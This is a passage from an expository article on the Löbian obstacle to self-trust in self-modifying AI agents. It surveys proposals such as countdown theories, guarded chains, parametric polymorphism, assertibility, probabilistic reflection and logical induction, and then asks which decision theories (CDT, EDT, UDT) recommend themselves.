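With each step down, the agent also loses the ability to prove some theorems. Goodstein sequences show how much it can lose between PA+1 and PA. To make one, write a starting number as a sum of powers of 2, with the exponents written the same way. Change every 2 to a 3 and subtract 1. Then write the result in powers of 3, change every 3 to a 4 and subtract 1, and so on. Starting from 3 gives 3, 3, 3, 2, 1, 0. Starting from 4 gives 4, 26, 41, 60, and the number of steps the sequence takes to come back down has more than 121 million digits. Reuben Goodstein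 proved in 1944 that every such sequence eventually reaches 0.

Laurie Kirby and Jeff Paris showed in 1982 that PA cannot prove Goodstein's theorem. PA can prove the theorem for any particular starting number, and it can also prove that "for every n, PA proves that the sequence starting from n reaches 0". But it cannot conclude that "for every n, the sequence starting from n reaches 0". PA+1 can, provided that its soundness schema covers formulas with a variable, so that it says "for every n, if PA proves φ(n), then φ(n) is true". A PA+1 agent that hands control to a PA agent therefore has a successor that cannot prove the theorem.

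### Accepting each proof without endorsing the policy

A PA agent that is given a PA proof of φ can check the proof and conclude φ. It can then also prove □φ → φ, because any conditional with a true conclusion is true. But it cannot prove in advance that everything PA proves is true. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) notes that the logician Raymond Smullyan called such reasoners "modest", meaning that they are confident of the particular beliefs they have proved but not of their beliefs in general.

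Even in simple arithmetic, a system can prove each case of a claim without being able to prove the claim for all cases. The *Provability Logic* entry gives the formula "x does not code a proof of a contradiction". For any particular number, such as 7 or 5,000, PA can prove the formula by checking that number. But PA cannot prove that the formula holds for all numbers, since that would be a proof of its own consistency.

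Gödel's and Löb's theorems apply to every consistent system with enough arithmetic, including those whose theorems are all true, so none of this is evidence that PA is unsound. An inconsistent system proves every sentence, including the claim that it is sound. Among systems of this strength, only the inconsistent ones can prove their own soundness. If an agent of this kind found a proof that all its proofs were correct, it would have learned that its axioms were inconsistent and had to be changed.

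The obstacle also gives the agent no reason to stop relying on PA, because failing to prove that PA is sound does not show that it is unsound or that another system would serve the goal better. The rule "act only on proofs in PA" is therefore neither self-endorsing nor self-undermining in this setting. Whether the agent keeps using the rule may depend on what its designers arranged for cases in which it can prove nothing about any of its options. If it carries on by default, it will keep the rule without having justified it. If its designers require it to prove that carrying on is safe, it will need the same proof that it could not find for an identical successor.

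The theorems also leave open whether people can know that PA is sound. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems* explains that the second theorem concerns what a system can derive within itself, and that for many systems mathematicians can show consistency by a conclusive argument from outside. Standard set theory, for example, proves that PA is consistent. As Encyclopedia.com's *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems* observes, anyone who accepts PA's axioms as true already regards them as consistent. They can add this consistency as a new axiom, but the larger system cannot prove its own consistency, so they are in the same position as before.

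Yudkowsky and Herreshoff showed that technical methods can avoid the obstacle, and they did not claim that it prevents anyone from building AI. But they thought these methods only partly resolved the puzzle of how a rational agent can coherently trust itself. Hibbard noted that AI's recent successes had come after researchers moved from logic to statistical learning. A system built by statistical learning normally acts without a proof, so Löb's theorem does not stop it from building a copy of itself. But it also lacks the guarantee about its successors that the proofs were meant to provide.

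*Problems of Self-reference in Self-improving Space-Time Embedded Intelligence* found that the obstacle can keep an agent from justifying "even obviously safe rewrites". It argued that the problem matters beyond the paper's own logical model, though how far beyond is uncertain. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* considers a reasoner that makes estimates and revises them as new arguments arrive. It suggests that such a reasoner could plausibly trust itself, because Löb's theorem does not seem to apply.

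## What lets a reasoner trust a successor as strong as itself?

An agent that acts only on proofs can hand control to a successor with a weaker formal system, but a chain that starts at PA+3 ends after three such handovers. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff wanted a design without this limit and set four requirements for it:

- **Indefinitely tiling trust:** each agent can approve a successor, without end, and no agent's reasoning falls below some fixed level of strength.
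- **Reflectively coherent quantified belief:** an agent that knows it can prove A(n) for each number n can conclude that A holds for every number.
- **Reflective trust:** an agent that has shown that a proof exists can act on its conclusion without writing the proof out, which might take longer than the agent has.
- **Naturalistic trust:** an agent can rely on reasoning it finds in the world. If an assistant that uses the same system reports a theorem, the agent need not check every line.

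The countdown from PA+n does not give trust that tiles indefinitely, but it does give a little naturalistic trust. A PA+1 agent can rely on an assistant that reasons in PA, though not on one that reasons in PA+1.

No consistent system of this kind can fully meet the requirement about quantified belief. PA fails it for Goodstein's theorem, and Weaver's *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* gives a general proof, using the sentence "g does not code a proof of a contradiction in this system". The system can prove that it proves this sentence for every g, because a calculation confirms the sentence when g codes no such proof, and otherwise the system is inconsistent and proves everything. But it cannot prove that no number codes such a proof, since that would prove its own consistency. A proposal can therefore offer only a substitute for this kind of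 belief.

### Trusting too much

Giving the agent an axiom that its own system is sound does not solve the problem, because by Löb's theorem the system is then inconsistent. The trouble also appears without formal logic. In *Problems of Self-reference in Self-improving Space-Time Embedded Intelligence*, Fallenstein and Soares describe an agent whose only goal is for a button to be pressed, no matter when. At each step it can press the button or do nothing. If it does nothing, it will face the same choice at the next step with the same code.

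The agent reasons that its later self will either press the button or have found an argument that the button will get pressed anyway, so it doesn't need to press the button now. It reasons the same way at every later step, so it never presses the button. Fallenstein and Soares call this the procrastination paradox.

A commenter on *reflective oracles and the procrastination paradox* pointed out the mistake, which is that each agent passes the task to the next with nothing to show that the passing ever stops. If the chain of successors must end, because the universe is finite or because the first agent built in a countdown like the one from PA+n, some agent eventually presses the button.

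An agent that reasons in ordinary set theory also presses the button, because it cannot prove that its later self's arguments will be sound. The Löbian obstacle therefore protects the agent in this case. Fallenstein and Soares warn that a good way around the obstacle must not reintroduce the paradox.

### Endless chains of theories

Perhaps each agent could trust a theory other than its own. Let T₀ consist of PA and the soundness schema for T₁, let T₁ consist of PA and the schema for T₂, and so on. Stiennon, in *Recursively-defined logical theories are well-defined*, reports a proof by Will Sawin and Benja Fallenstein that exactly one sequence of theories fits this definition, even though the definition looks circular because it never reaches an already specified theory.

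Unfortunately, every theory in this sequence is inconsistent. To see why, add to PA the claim that at least one theory in the sequence is consistent, and call the result U. Someone reasoning in U can argue as follows:

1. Some Tₙ is consistent.
2. Tₙ proves that Tₙ₊₁ is consistent, so it proves everything that U assumes.
3. Since a consistent theory proves all of U's assumptions, U is consistent.

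U proves its own consistency, so by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem U is inconsistent. PA therefore refutes the added claim, and since PA proves only truths about numbers, no theory in the sequence is consistent. This holds for any computable sequence for which PA can prove, as a single general statement, that each theory proves the next one consistent. *Descending sequences in reflection hierarchies* (Łełyk and Walsh, 2025) credits the general result to Friedman, Smoryński and Solovay.

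Yudkowsky and Herreshoff prevented the collapse with a guard condition, which uses ZF, the standard axioms of set theory. In their version, Tₙ adds to PA, for every sentence φ, the axiom

if n does not code a proof of a contradiction in ZF, then (if Tₙ₊₁ proves φ, then φ).

Suppose ZF is consistent. For any particular n, PA can prove by calculation that n meets the condition, so Tₙ still proves the whole soundness schema for Tₙ₊₁. An agent that uses Tₙ can then approve one that uses Tₙ₊₁, and the chain can continue indefinitely. But PA cannot prove that every number meets the condition, because that would prove that ZF is consistent. So PA also cannot prove the general statement that caused the collapse.

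To show that these theories are consistent, first suppose within ZF that ZF is inconsistent. Some smallest number n then codes a contradiction. The condition fails at n, so Tₙ is PA, the theory before it is PA+1, and T₀ is PA+n. ZF proves that all of these are consistent, so it proves that if ZF is inconsistent, T₀ is consistent. Now suppose T₀ were inconsistent. ZF could verify the contradiction by calculation and so prove its own consistency. By Gödel's theorem, it can do that only if it is inconsistent. So if ZF is consistent, T₀ is too.

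However, every theory in the guarded chain also proves the false claim that ZF is inconsistent. If we add to each Tₙ the claim that ZF is consistent, the enlarged theories prove that every number meets the condition. Each then proves the next enlarged theory consistent, so they become inconsistent by the same argument as before. When adding a claim to a theory produces a contradiction, the original theory already proves that the claim is false. An agent using T₀ would therefore be certain that a search through all the numbers would find a contradiction in ZF, even though it could confirm that any number it checked did not give one.

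*An infinitely descending sequence of sound theories each proving the next consistent* describes a repair that Fallenstein worked out with Paul Christiano. The axiom of Tₙ now states only that if n meets the condition, Tₙ₊₁ is consistent. Because Tₙ₊₁ is consistent, the axiom is true, and so is everything else Tₙ proves.

This weaker trust is enough for goals whose failure a single observation could reveal, such as "the reservoir never overflows", provided that a computer could simulate the reservoir. If Tₙ₊₁ proved that a plan would never cause an overflow, but the plan did cause one at some hour, Tₙ₊₁ could also prove by calculation that the overflow occurs, so it would be inconsistent. An agent that knows Tₙ₊₁ is consistent can therefore rely on its proofs of such claims. The button goal does not have this form, because seeing the button unpressed at any given time cannot rule out a later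 press.

Fallenstein and Soares extended the method to agents that compare discounted scores. Discounting limits how much the distant future can add to a score, so if one plan is worse than another, summing over finitely many rounds is enough to show it.

Each successor in this chain is still slightly weaker than its maker, since Tₙ proves that Tₙ₊₁ is consistent and Tₙ₊₁ cannot prove this itself. But logicians measure the strength of theories with ordinals, which extend the counting numbers past infinity, and no sequence of ordinals can decrease forever. Fallenstein notes that all the theories therefore have the same strength by this measure from some point on.

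Łełyk and Walsh describe computable chains of theories in which each theory proves that the next is right about claims like "every request eventually gets an answer". Pakhomov and Walsh showed that such trust cannot extend to claims with one more layer, such as "for every margin of error, there is a time after which the program stays within it". If every theory in a computable chain is right about claims of this complexity, they cannot each prove that the next is right about them too.

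### Safe for κ steps

Benja Fallenstein's other proposal, parametric polymorphism, lets every agent in the chain use the same theory. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff included it in their paper. The name comes from programming, where it means code that works unchanged on any type of data.

The theory adds to PA a symbol κ (kappa), which stands for some natural number that nobody specifies. It also adds, for every statement φ about κ, the axiom

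if κ > 0 and this theory proves φ(κ), then φ(κ − 1).

An agent may perform an act only if it can prove that the act is safe for κ steps. Suppose the reservoir program can hand control, in one step, to a successor with the same theory and the same rule. If κ is 0, the handover is trivially safe for κ steps. If κ is greater than 0, the successor will act only on a proof that its act is safe for κ steps, and the axiom lets the reservoir program conclude that the act is safe for κ − 1 steps. The reservoir program can also check that the handover step is safe, which makes κ steps in all. It may therefore approve the successor, which can approve its own successor in the same way.

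The theory is also sound. When κ is 0, the new axioms are true because their condition fails. If all the theorems are true when κ is 5, then the axioms, and therefore the theorems, are true when κ is 6, and the same reasoning applies to every other number. So if the agent has proved that an act is safe for κ steps, the act is safe for any number of steps.

The agent cannot draw that conclusion itself. It cannot even prove that κ is greater than 0, because its theorems must also be true when κ is 0. If an assistant proves that an act is safe for κ steps, the agent can conclude only that the act is safe for κ − 1 steps, so the assistant must prove one step more than the agent needs. The method also suits only some goals. If the goal is for a button to be pressed within κ steps, an unpressed button does not meet it when κ is 0, so the agent cannot use the method to justify leaving the button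 to its successor.

### Letting another agent think, or letting it act

Most of Weaver's paper concerns how a machine could use someone else's reasoning and then act for itself. A simple change would let the machine act after proving either a sentence A or the sentence "A is provable". It could then use an assistant's theorems, and also act on a proof that it had shown to exist but had no time to write out.

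But this change does not cover every case. The machine might prove that each A(n) is provable without being able to prove that A holds for every n. Or it might prove "either A is true or A is provable" without proving either half. Removing all mentions of provability would go too far. PA proves that if PA proves its own consistency, then PA proves 0 = 1. Removing the mentions of provability turns this into "if PA is consistent, then 0 = 1", which is false.

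Weaver's solution adds a term, "assertible", for a sentence that has a perfect rational justification. The rules allow the machine to infer "A is assertible" from A, but they include no general principle for inferring A from "A is assertible". The enlarged system can then prove that all its own theorems are assertible. This does not conflict with Löb's theorem, because the system does not prove that they are all true.

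Under a further rule, "A is assertible" permits any act that A would permit. This lets the machine use its assistant's theorems. If it knows that every A(n) is provable, it can conclude that "A holds for every n" is assertible, and act on that. That conclusion serves as a substitute for the quantified belief that no system can have in general. Weaver also proved that if the original system is sound, the enlarged one never proves that a false sentence of arithmetic is assertible, so the new rule never permits an act based on such a sentence.

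Handing over the power to act is harder, because the first agent must endorse in advance every judgement the second might make. One answer is to have the second agent only prove theorems, while the first takes all the actions. For a machine that rewrites itself, this could mean leaving some parts of its code unchanged.

Weaver also gave a construction that lets successors act. The first agent may act if it can show that reaching the goal is assertible to degree κ₁, meaning that "it is assertible that" is repeated κ₁ times before the statement of the goal. The second agent must show this to degree κ₂, and so on, with each κ one greater than the next. Ordinary natural numbers cannot decrease forever, but any finite part of a proof mentions only finitely many of these symbols, and large enough numbers can replace them. All the agents use the same formal system. Weaver called the construction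 nonstandard and doubted that the problem, as stated, had a standard solution.

### Probabilities in place of proofs

Fallenstein and Soares acknowledged that real agents probably would not base all their behaviour on formal proofs, in the abstract accompanying the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's announcement *New report*. They used proofs because proofs seemed to be the best available formal model of reasoning about a successor without predicting its actions. An agent that uses probabilities could trust its own judgement highly without claiming to be infallible.

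In *Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic* (2013), Christiano, Yudkowsky and colleagues asked how much a reasoner could know about its own probabilities. Let P(φ) be the probability it gives to φ. Their reflection principle requires, for every sentence φ and all fractions a and b, that

if a < P(φ) < b, then P("a < P(φ) < b") = 1.

The reasoner is certain of its own probabilities to within any margin of error, but it need not know them exactly. A reasoner that knew them exactly would contradict itself over the sentence G, "the probability I give to G is below ½". If it gave G a probability below ½, it would know this and be certain that G was true. If it gave G ½ or more, it would know that too and be certain that G was false.

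A reasoner with only approximate self-knowledge can give G a probability of exactly ½. It is certain that this probability lies between 0.49 and 0.51, or in any narrower range around ½, but unsure whether it is slightly below ½. Christiano and colleagues proved that probabilities satisfying the principle exist for every sentence in the language, including sentences about those probabilities.

No program can compute such probabilities, because it would have to give probability 1 to every provable sentence and 0 to every refutable one. The principle avoids the paradox about G, but Fallenstein and Soares report that the system falls into the procrastination paradox in almost the same form as systems based on proof.

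*Logical Induction* (2016), by Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, describes a program that computes probabilities for logical sentences and improves them day by day. It treats each probability as the price of a bet that pays 1 if the sentence is true. The prices must prevent any trader using an efficient strategy from making unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount.

Garrabrant and colleagues proved that such a reasoner comes to trust its later self. Write Pₙ for its probabilities on day n, Eₙ for its expectations that day, and f(n) for some later day. Let φₙ be the sentence under consideration, and let pₙ be a threshold. The formula is

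Eₙ[ 1(φₙ) × Ind(P_f(n)(φₙ) > pₙ) ] ≳ pₙ × Eₙ[ Ind(P_f(n)(φₙ) > pₙ) ].

Here 1(φₙ) is 1 if the sentence φₙ is true and 0 otherwise. Ind is 0 if the later probability is not above the threshold, 1 if it is clearly above, and rises from 0 to 1 over a narrow range in between. This gradual rise serves the same purpose as the margins of error in the reflection principle. The sign ≳ means "at least, apart from an error that shrinks to zero as n grows".

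Suppose the threshold is 0.9 and the reasoner thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that its later self will give φₙ a probability above 0.9. By the formula, it now gives a probability of about 0.45 or more to both its later self being that confident and φₙ being true. So its probability for φₙ, given that its later self is that confident, is about 0.45/0.5 = 0.9 or more.

The theorem puts no limit on the error on any given day, so a designer cannot use it to work out when the trust becomes reliable. The threshold must also be below 1, since no later probability can exceed 1, so the reasoner never obtains the certainty that the soundness schema would provide. The result covers only the later beliefs of the same program, so it does not show that a successor with a different design would reason well, or that any successor would act well. The program is also far too slow for practical use. Results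 about agents that choose acts by expected value need further assumptions about how those agents make decisions, and *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) sketches some for versions of updateless decision theory.

### Giving up introspection

Another way to escape Löb's theorem is to drop one of the facts its proof needs. Ahrenbach's *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) proposes two logics of knowledge and belief that both leave out two common axioms. Under negative introspection, an agent that does not know something knows that it does not know it. Under positive introspection, an agent that believes something also believes that it believes it. Positive introspection plays the same role in Löb's proof as "checking the check".

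Both logics keep the axioms that whatever an agent knows is true and that its beliefs are consistent. Each adds a modest condition on belief. In one logic, an agent believes a claim only if it does not believe that it does not know the claim. In the other, an agent believes a claim only if it does not know that it does not know the claim.

Löb's proof fails without introspection, but another contradiction remains if the agents can consider sentences about their own knowledge, as Ahrenbach intends. One such sentence, D, is "I do not know D". If the agent knew D, D would be true, and the agent would not know it. So the agent does not know D. This is what D states, so the logic proves D. But both logics include the rule that agents know whatever the logic proves, so the agent also knows D, which is a contradiction. This argument, which the logician Richard Montague published in 1963, uses no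 introspection. The logics therefore need a further restriction, either on self-referring sentences or on which theorems an agent knows.

The reservoir programs could not give up introspection either. When they have a proof, they can verify this by calculation, so any program that equates knowledge with proof in a system like PA automatically has positive introspection.

### Approving only what one can check

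In June, a more general result appeared in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026). For a wide class of rules that turn any program into a modified one, no algorithm can decide for every program whether it would keep its safety status after the change. Keeping that status is a property of a program's behaviour that some programs have and others lack. The proof applies Rice's theorem, which states that no algorithm can decide for every program whether it has such a property.

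The theorem does not support Gumbau Mezquita's conclusion that no algorithm can decide whether a program known to be safe now will be safe after its next change. In the paper's example, a program is safe if it gives an answer for every input, and the modification makes every program fail on all inputs except 0. No program is safe after this modification, so if we know that a program is safe now, we also know that it will be unsafe afterward. The undecidability comes entirely from not knowing which programs are safe before the change.

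A different example does support the conclusion. Suppose the modification takes a program's answer to input 0 as the code number of a second program. The modified program answers input n only if the second program has not stopped within n steps. Even if the original program is safe, deciding whether the modified program is safe requires deciding whether the second program ever stops, and Alan Turing showed that no algorithm can do that in general.

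But an agent that chooses its own successors does not need to decide whether every possible program is safe. It can search for a proof that a proposed successor is safe and reject any proposal for which it finds none, including the example above. Gumbau Mezquita agrees that the theorem need not apply if designers allow only a small, fixed set of changes, but notes that this reduces the capacity for self-improvement. An agent that requires proof will also reject some safe successors, perhaps including some of the most capable.

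Testing alone cannot replace such proofs. Gumbau Mezquita shows that a program can pass any finite set of tests and still behave badly on every other input. The result does not apply to a checker that reads the program's code, as the builder of the reservoir program does.

| Approach | What it secures | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Countdown from PA+n | Justified trust through n handovers | The chain ends, and each successor can prove less |
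| Guarded chain with soundness schemas | Endless handovers, with full trust in the next theory | Every agent proves, falsely, that ZF is inconsistent |
| Guarded chain with consistency only | Endless handovers between sound theories | Trust covers only claims that a single counterexample would refute |
| Parametric polymorphism | Endless handovers with one sound theory | Goals must take the form "safe for κ steps" |
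| Assertibility | Permission to act on an assistant's theorems, or on proofs known to exist | Successors may reason but not act, unless the agents accept a nonstandard construction |
| Probabilistic reflection | Self-knowledge to within any margin of error | No program can compute the probabilities, and the procrastination paradox returns |
| Logical induction | Trust in one's own later probabilities, in the long run | No guarantee by any given day, and none about acts |
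| Löb-safe logics | Knowledge that whatever one knows is true, without Löb's theorem | Both kinds of introspection, and some further limit on self-reference |
| Approving only checkable successors | A proof of safety for every successor approved | The agent rejects some successors that are safe |

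## Which decision theories recommend themselves?

An agent can trust everything its successor believes and still object to how the successor will choose. Two agents with the same goal and beliefs may act differently because they follow different decision theories, which are rules for choosing an act when the agent is unsure of the results. An agent that can rewrite itself can use its decision theory to decide which decision theory to have.

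### Newcomb's problem, before and after the prediction

Causal decision theory (CDT), which ranks acts by their causal effects, is the standard theory among academics. Its best-known difficulty is Newcomb's problem. A transparent box holds $1,000, and an opaque box holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. An agent may take both boxes or only the opaque one. A predictor that is right 99 per cent of the time has already put the million in the opaque box if it expected the agent to take only that box, and left the box empty otherwise.

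When the agent chooses, the money is already in place. Taking both boxes makes the agent $1,000 richer whatever the opaque box holds, so CDT recommends "two-boxing" over "one-boxing".

Now suppose that the predictor will not examine the agent until tomorrow, and that the agent can rewrite itself tonight. The rewrite will affect what the predictor finds, so CDT counts its effect on the opaque box:

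- becoming a one-boxer is worth 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000
- remaining a two-boxer is worth 0.01 × $1,000,000 + $1,000 = $11,000

CDT therefore recommends becoming an agent that will later do what CDT would then advise against. If the predictor is right with probability p, the expected value is 1,000,000p with rewriting and 1,000,000(1 − p) + 1,000 without it, so rewriting is better whenever p is above 0.5005, only slightly better than chance.

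Soares and Fallenstein (2014) made the same point with a Prisoner's Dilemma in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*. Two agents each choose whether to cooperate or defect, without communicating. They get 2 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect, while a lone defector gets 3 and leaves the other with 0. Suppose an agent is about to be copied and will then play against its copy. Once the copy exists, neither can affect what the other does. If the copy cooperates with probability p, cooperating is worth 2p and defecting is worth 2p + 1, so CDT recommends defecting. The copy reasons identically, and each gets 1. Before the copying, the agent could change both players by rewriting itself, so CDT recommends becoming an agent that cooperates, and each then gets 2.

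The argument also works for imperfect copies. Against an opponent that matches the agent's move 90 per cent of the time, an agent that cooperates averages 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 and one that defects averages 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 3 = 1.2.

Soares and Fallenstein describe CDT as "not self-recommending", a term they take from the philosophers Brian Skyrms (1982) and Christopher Meacham (2010). They also cite Skyrms for the point that choosing a decision procedure is itself a decision problem. A theory is self-recommending if an agent who uses it to solve that problem chooses the same theory. Demski and colleagues treat self-recommendation as a strict test of rationality, because they consider a theory that recommends switching to another "in some sense inconsistent".

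### What CDT would turn itself into

Soares and Fallenstein rejected the suggestion that designers could start with CDT and let the agent replace it with a better theory, because the theory CDT would choose is only a partial improvement.

An agent that follows CDT judges a rewrite of itself by what the rewrite causes. A change made tonight can affect a predictor that examines the agent tomorrow, but not one that examined it yesterday. The agent therefore prefers a successor that one-boxes with tomorrow's predictor and two-boxes with yesterday's. More exactly, it prefers a successor that always does what would have been best given everything the agent could still affect when it made the change.

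If the agent misses its chance, CDT stops recommending the change. Suppose the agent facing a Prisoner's Dilemma could have rewritten itself before it was copied but did not, and each copy now has another opportunity. CDT advises both copies to stay as they are, because each treats the other's decision as outside its control. Each copy wants the same outcomes the agent wanted before, but counts fewer things as effects of its choice.

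Soares and Fallenstein's "retro blackmail" problem shows how someone could exploit this. A researcher has obtained the original code of a wealthy trading program. The researcher can release a virus that will cost them both $150 million unless the program pays the researcher $100 million, but will release it only if confident that the program will pay. Before the researcher decides, the program can rewrite itself to refuse. The researcher knows this and studies the original code to predict whether it will.

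A program whose code leads it to modify itself to refuse payment is safe, because the researcher will foresee the refusal. But a CDT agent assumes its choice cannot affect the researcher's copy of its code. If that copy would refuse to pay, there will be no virus, and the agent gains nothing by changing itself. If the copy would pay, the virus is coming, and refusing will cost the agent $150 million instead of $100 million. So the agent doesn't change itself and remains open to blackmail. Soares and Fallenstein calculate that if the agent were sure the copy would decline the change, it would pay up to $49 million to avoid being changed itself.

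The CDT agent ignores the prediction even though the researcher makes it after the agent's opportunity to change. The relevant time is when the researcher obtained the information about the agent.

The successor is more stable than CDT. It always acts as the agent would have wanted at the moment of the change, so by the standards of that moment it has nothing to gain from changing again. But those standards depend on an arbitrary date. Suppose one CDT agent rewrites itself on Monday and another on Wednesday, and a predictor examines both on Tuesday. The Monday agent will one-box and the Wednesday agent will two-box, and each would keep its own rule. Yudkowsky called such a property a reflectively consistent degree of freedom.

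### Choosing before the evidence comes in

Evidential decision theory (EDT) recommends the act the agent would be most pleased to learn it will perform. In Newcomb's problem, an agent that learns it will one-box can expect $990,000, and one that learns it will two-box can expect $11,000, so EDT recommends one-boxing.

However, EDT also recommends its own replacement in some cases. Soares and Fallenstein describe an investment program that assigns a 0.4 per cent probability to a scandal that would cost it $150 million. An honest researcher finds out whether the scandal is real and predicts whether the program would pay $100 million if it received a certain message. The researcher sends the message only if there is no scandal and the program would pay, or there is a scandal and the program would not. The message explains the situation and asks for the money.

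An EDT agent that receives the message pays, because paying is evidence that there is no scandal. A program that would pay has an expected loss of 0.996 × $100 million + 0.004 × $150 million = $100.2 million. A program that would refuse has an expected loss of only 0.004 × $150 million = $0.6 million. If an EDT agent foresaw the scheme before the researcher examined it, EDT would recommend becoming a program that refuses.

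Both theories also fail to recommend themselves in counterfactual mugging, a problem Vladimir Nesov published in 2009. Omega, a perfect predictor, tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, Omega asks the agent for $10. If it lands tails, Omega gives the agent $100, but only if the agent would have paid after heads. Once the agent knows the coin landed heads, paying only loses $10, so CDT and EDT agents refuse. Before the toss, being an agent that pays has an expected value of ½ × (−$10) + ½ × $100 = $45, so both theories would recommend becoming one.

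Wei Dai's *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009) proposed what became known as updateless decision theory (UDT). It recommends whatever act was best by the beliefs the agent had before making any observations. After heads, a UDT agent pays the $10 because it would have wanted to commit itself to paying, and it does not need to rewrite itself first.

Dai's proposal also changed what an agent counts as the result of its choice. Dai asked the reader to imagine being a decision algorithm, which may run in several places at once, such as in an agent and in a program that calls the same code. The algorithm's choice settles its output everywhere it runs. A UDT agent playing against its copy therefore compares 2 each if it cooperates with 1 each if it defects, and cooperates. Soares and Fallenstein argue that UDT needs this second idea, since a version of CDT that only settled its plans in advance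 would still pay the retro blackmailer. But they wrote that nobody had a fully satisfactory way to work out what would follow if an algorithm gave an output it does not actually give.

An agent that follows updateless decision theory (UDT) still responds to evidence. In one of Dai's examples, an urn holds five red and five white balls, and a program must state the probability that each ball drawn will be red. The best plan, judged before the first draw, is to answer each time with the share of red balls among those left. After one red ball is drawn, that share is 4/9, the same answer ordinary updating would give. UDT departs from ordinary updating only when what an agent would do after one observation affects what happens elsewhere.

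Dai later found a flaw in this first version, now called UDT 1.0, which chooses one act at a time. Suppose an experimenter asks an agent to press a red or a green button, erases its memory of the choice, tells it that this is the second time, and asks again. The agent knows throughout that it earns $10 if it presses green both times, $5 if it presses red both times, and nothing otherwise.

If the agent thinks it presses green on the other occasion with probability q, green is worth 10q and red is worth 5(1 − q), so red is better whenever q is below 1/3. A pessimistic UDT 1.0 agent can therefore press red twice and earn $5. In 2010 Dai proposed UDT 1.1, which compares whole policies and so chooses to press green on both occasions, earning $10.

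Demski and colleagues write the two rules as formulas. Let o be an observation, π\* the policy the agent actually follows, u its utility, and E an expectation according to its prior:

UDT 1.0: π\*(o) = the act a with the highest E(u | π\*(o) = a)

UDT 1.1: π\* = the policy π with the highest E(u | π\* = π)

UDT 1.0 can also be self-undermining, because a pessimistic UDT 1.0 agent that foresaw the button game would have a reason to turn itself into a UDT 1.1 agent.

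### Why UDT 1.1 has no reason to rewrite itself

Many people had expected UDT to tile, but Demski and colleagues knew of no published proof when they gave theirs in March 2025. Their proof relies on comparing an agent that rewrites itself with one that behaves the same way without rewriting itself.

In their model, a policy lists one act for each possible observation. Some acts are self-modifying, meaning they determine what the agent will do after certain other observations. Every self-modifying act has a lookalike that appears the same without changing the agent. For example, a robot that could alter its own circuits with a soldering iron could instead pretend to do so, and no observer could tell the difference.

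We find a policy's effective policy by replacing a self-modifying act with its lookalike, replacing the planned acts it would have altered with the acts it would have forced, and repeating this until no self-modifying acts remain. For example, the policy "on Monday, rewrite myself to one-box; on Tuesday, two-box" has the effective policy "on Monday, pretend to rewrite myself; on Tuesday, one-box", because the rewrite would override the plan for Tuesday. Anyone watching would see the same behaviour from both.

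The model requires this procedure to end in exactly one policy, so it leaves out rewrites that conflict or loop forever. It also assumes that every rewrite is certain to work.

The proof assumes what Demski and colleagues call Policy Fairness, the condition that the agent expects the same utility from any two policies with the same effective policy. This draws on Yudkowsky's idea that a fair world may reward or punish agents for what they do, but not for how they reach the decision. It would be fair to penalise agents for walking east, since any agent can walk another way, but not for having been written in C++.

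Write eff(π) for the effective policy of π. The proof is then short:

1. Take any policy π that includes a self-modifying act.
2. The policy eff(π) has no self-modifying acts left to remove, so eff(eff(π)) = eff(π).
3. The policies π and eff(π) therefore have the same effective policy, and by Policy Fairness the agent expects the same utility from each.
4. So for every policy that involves rewriting, some policy that involves none is just as good.

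UDT 1.1 never strictly prefers to rewrite itself, because it already chooses the policy with the highest expected utility. A CDT agent can prefer a rewrite, because resolving to follow a policy does not bind it. In Newcomb's problem, it may resolve on Monday to one-box, but on Tuesday it will reconsider and two-box unless it has rewritten itself to one-box.

The theorem rules out only a strict preference, so a UDT 1.1 agent may still be indifferent between keeping its theory and replacing it with something that behaves the same way. Hibbard's result about optimal policies has the same limitation.

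Demski and colleagues found the theorem unsatisfying for another reason. A UDT 1.1 agent chooses its response to every possible situation in advance, in a single calculation, so no part of it has to trust another. No real agent can do that. A theorem about trust should also satisfy the Vingean principle, and so cover an agent that does not yet know what it will do later.

### An agent that does not know its next move

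UDT 1.0 makes each choice only when it arises, so it suits the purpose better. Demski and colleagues began by assuming that if a policy is at least as good overall as the agent's own, each of its acts also looks at least as good when judged separately. This assumption excludes cases like the button game and quickly leads to a theorem. But the agent then trusts itself because of what they call a "bold and unjustifiable assumption" that its own decisions are good. They wanted the trust to come from the agent's reasoning about how it decides.

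Suppose that on Monday the agent can perform a rewrite, m, which will force it to do b on Tuesday. Let m̂ be the lookalike of m, and let V(…) be the utility the agent expects, by its prior, if it does whatever is in the brackets. The best option is called the "argmax" in mathematics, which gives one of the five assumptions its name:

- **Limited self-modification:** each rewrite fixes the agent's act after exactly one other observation, and it cannot force a further rewrite.
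- **Fine-grained fairness:** rewriting is worth exactly as much as pretending to rewrite and then doing b on Tuesday anyway.
- **Faith in joint argmax:** the agent need not know which pair of acts for Monday and Tuesday is best. Told only that on Tuesday it will do its part of the best pair, it can still choose a Monday act from which it expects at least that pair's value.
- **Action coordination:** the agent is certain that the Tuesday act that looks best by itself is also the Tuesday part of the best pair.
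- **Knowledge of the decision procedure:** the agent is certain that it chooses by UDT 1.0, though it may not know what it will choose.

The proof compares the rewrite with the best "ordinary" act available to the agent on Monday, meaning the best act that involves no self-modification.

| Step | Value | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | V(m) | the value of rewriting |
| 2 | = V(m̂, b) | fine-grained fairness |
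| 3 | ≤ the highest V(a, b) for any ordinary act a | m̂ is one of the ordinary acts |
| 4 | ≤ the highest V(a, c) for any ordinary act a and any Tuesday act c | b is one of the Tuesday acts |
| 5 | ≤ the highest V(a, "on Tuesday I do my part of the best pair") | faith in joint argmax |
| 6 | = the highest V(a, "on Tuesday I do whatever looks best by itself") | action coordination |
| 7 | = the highest V(a) | knowledge of the decision procedure |

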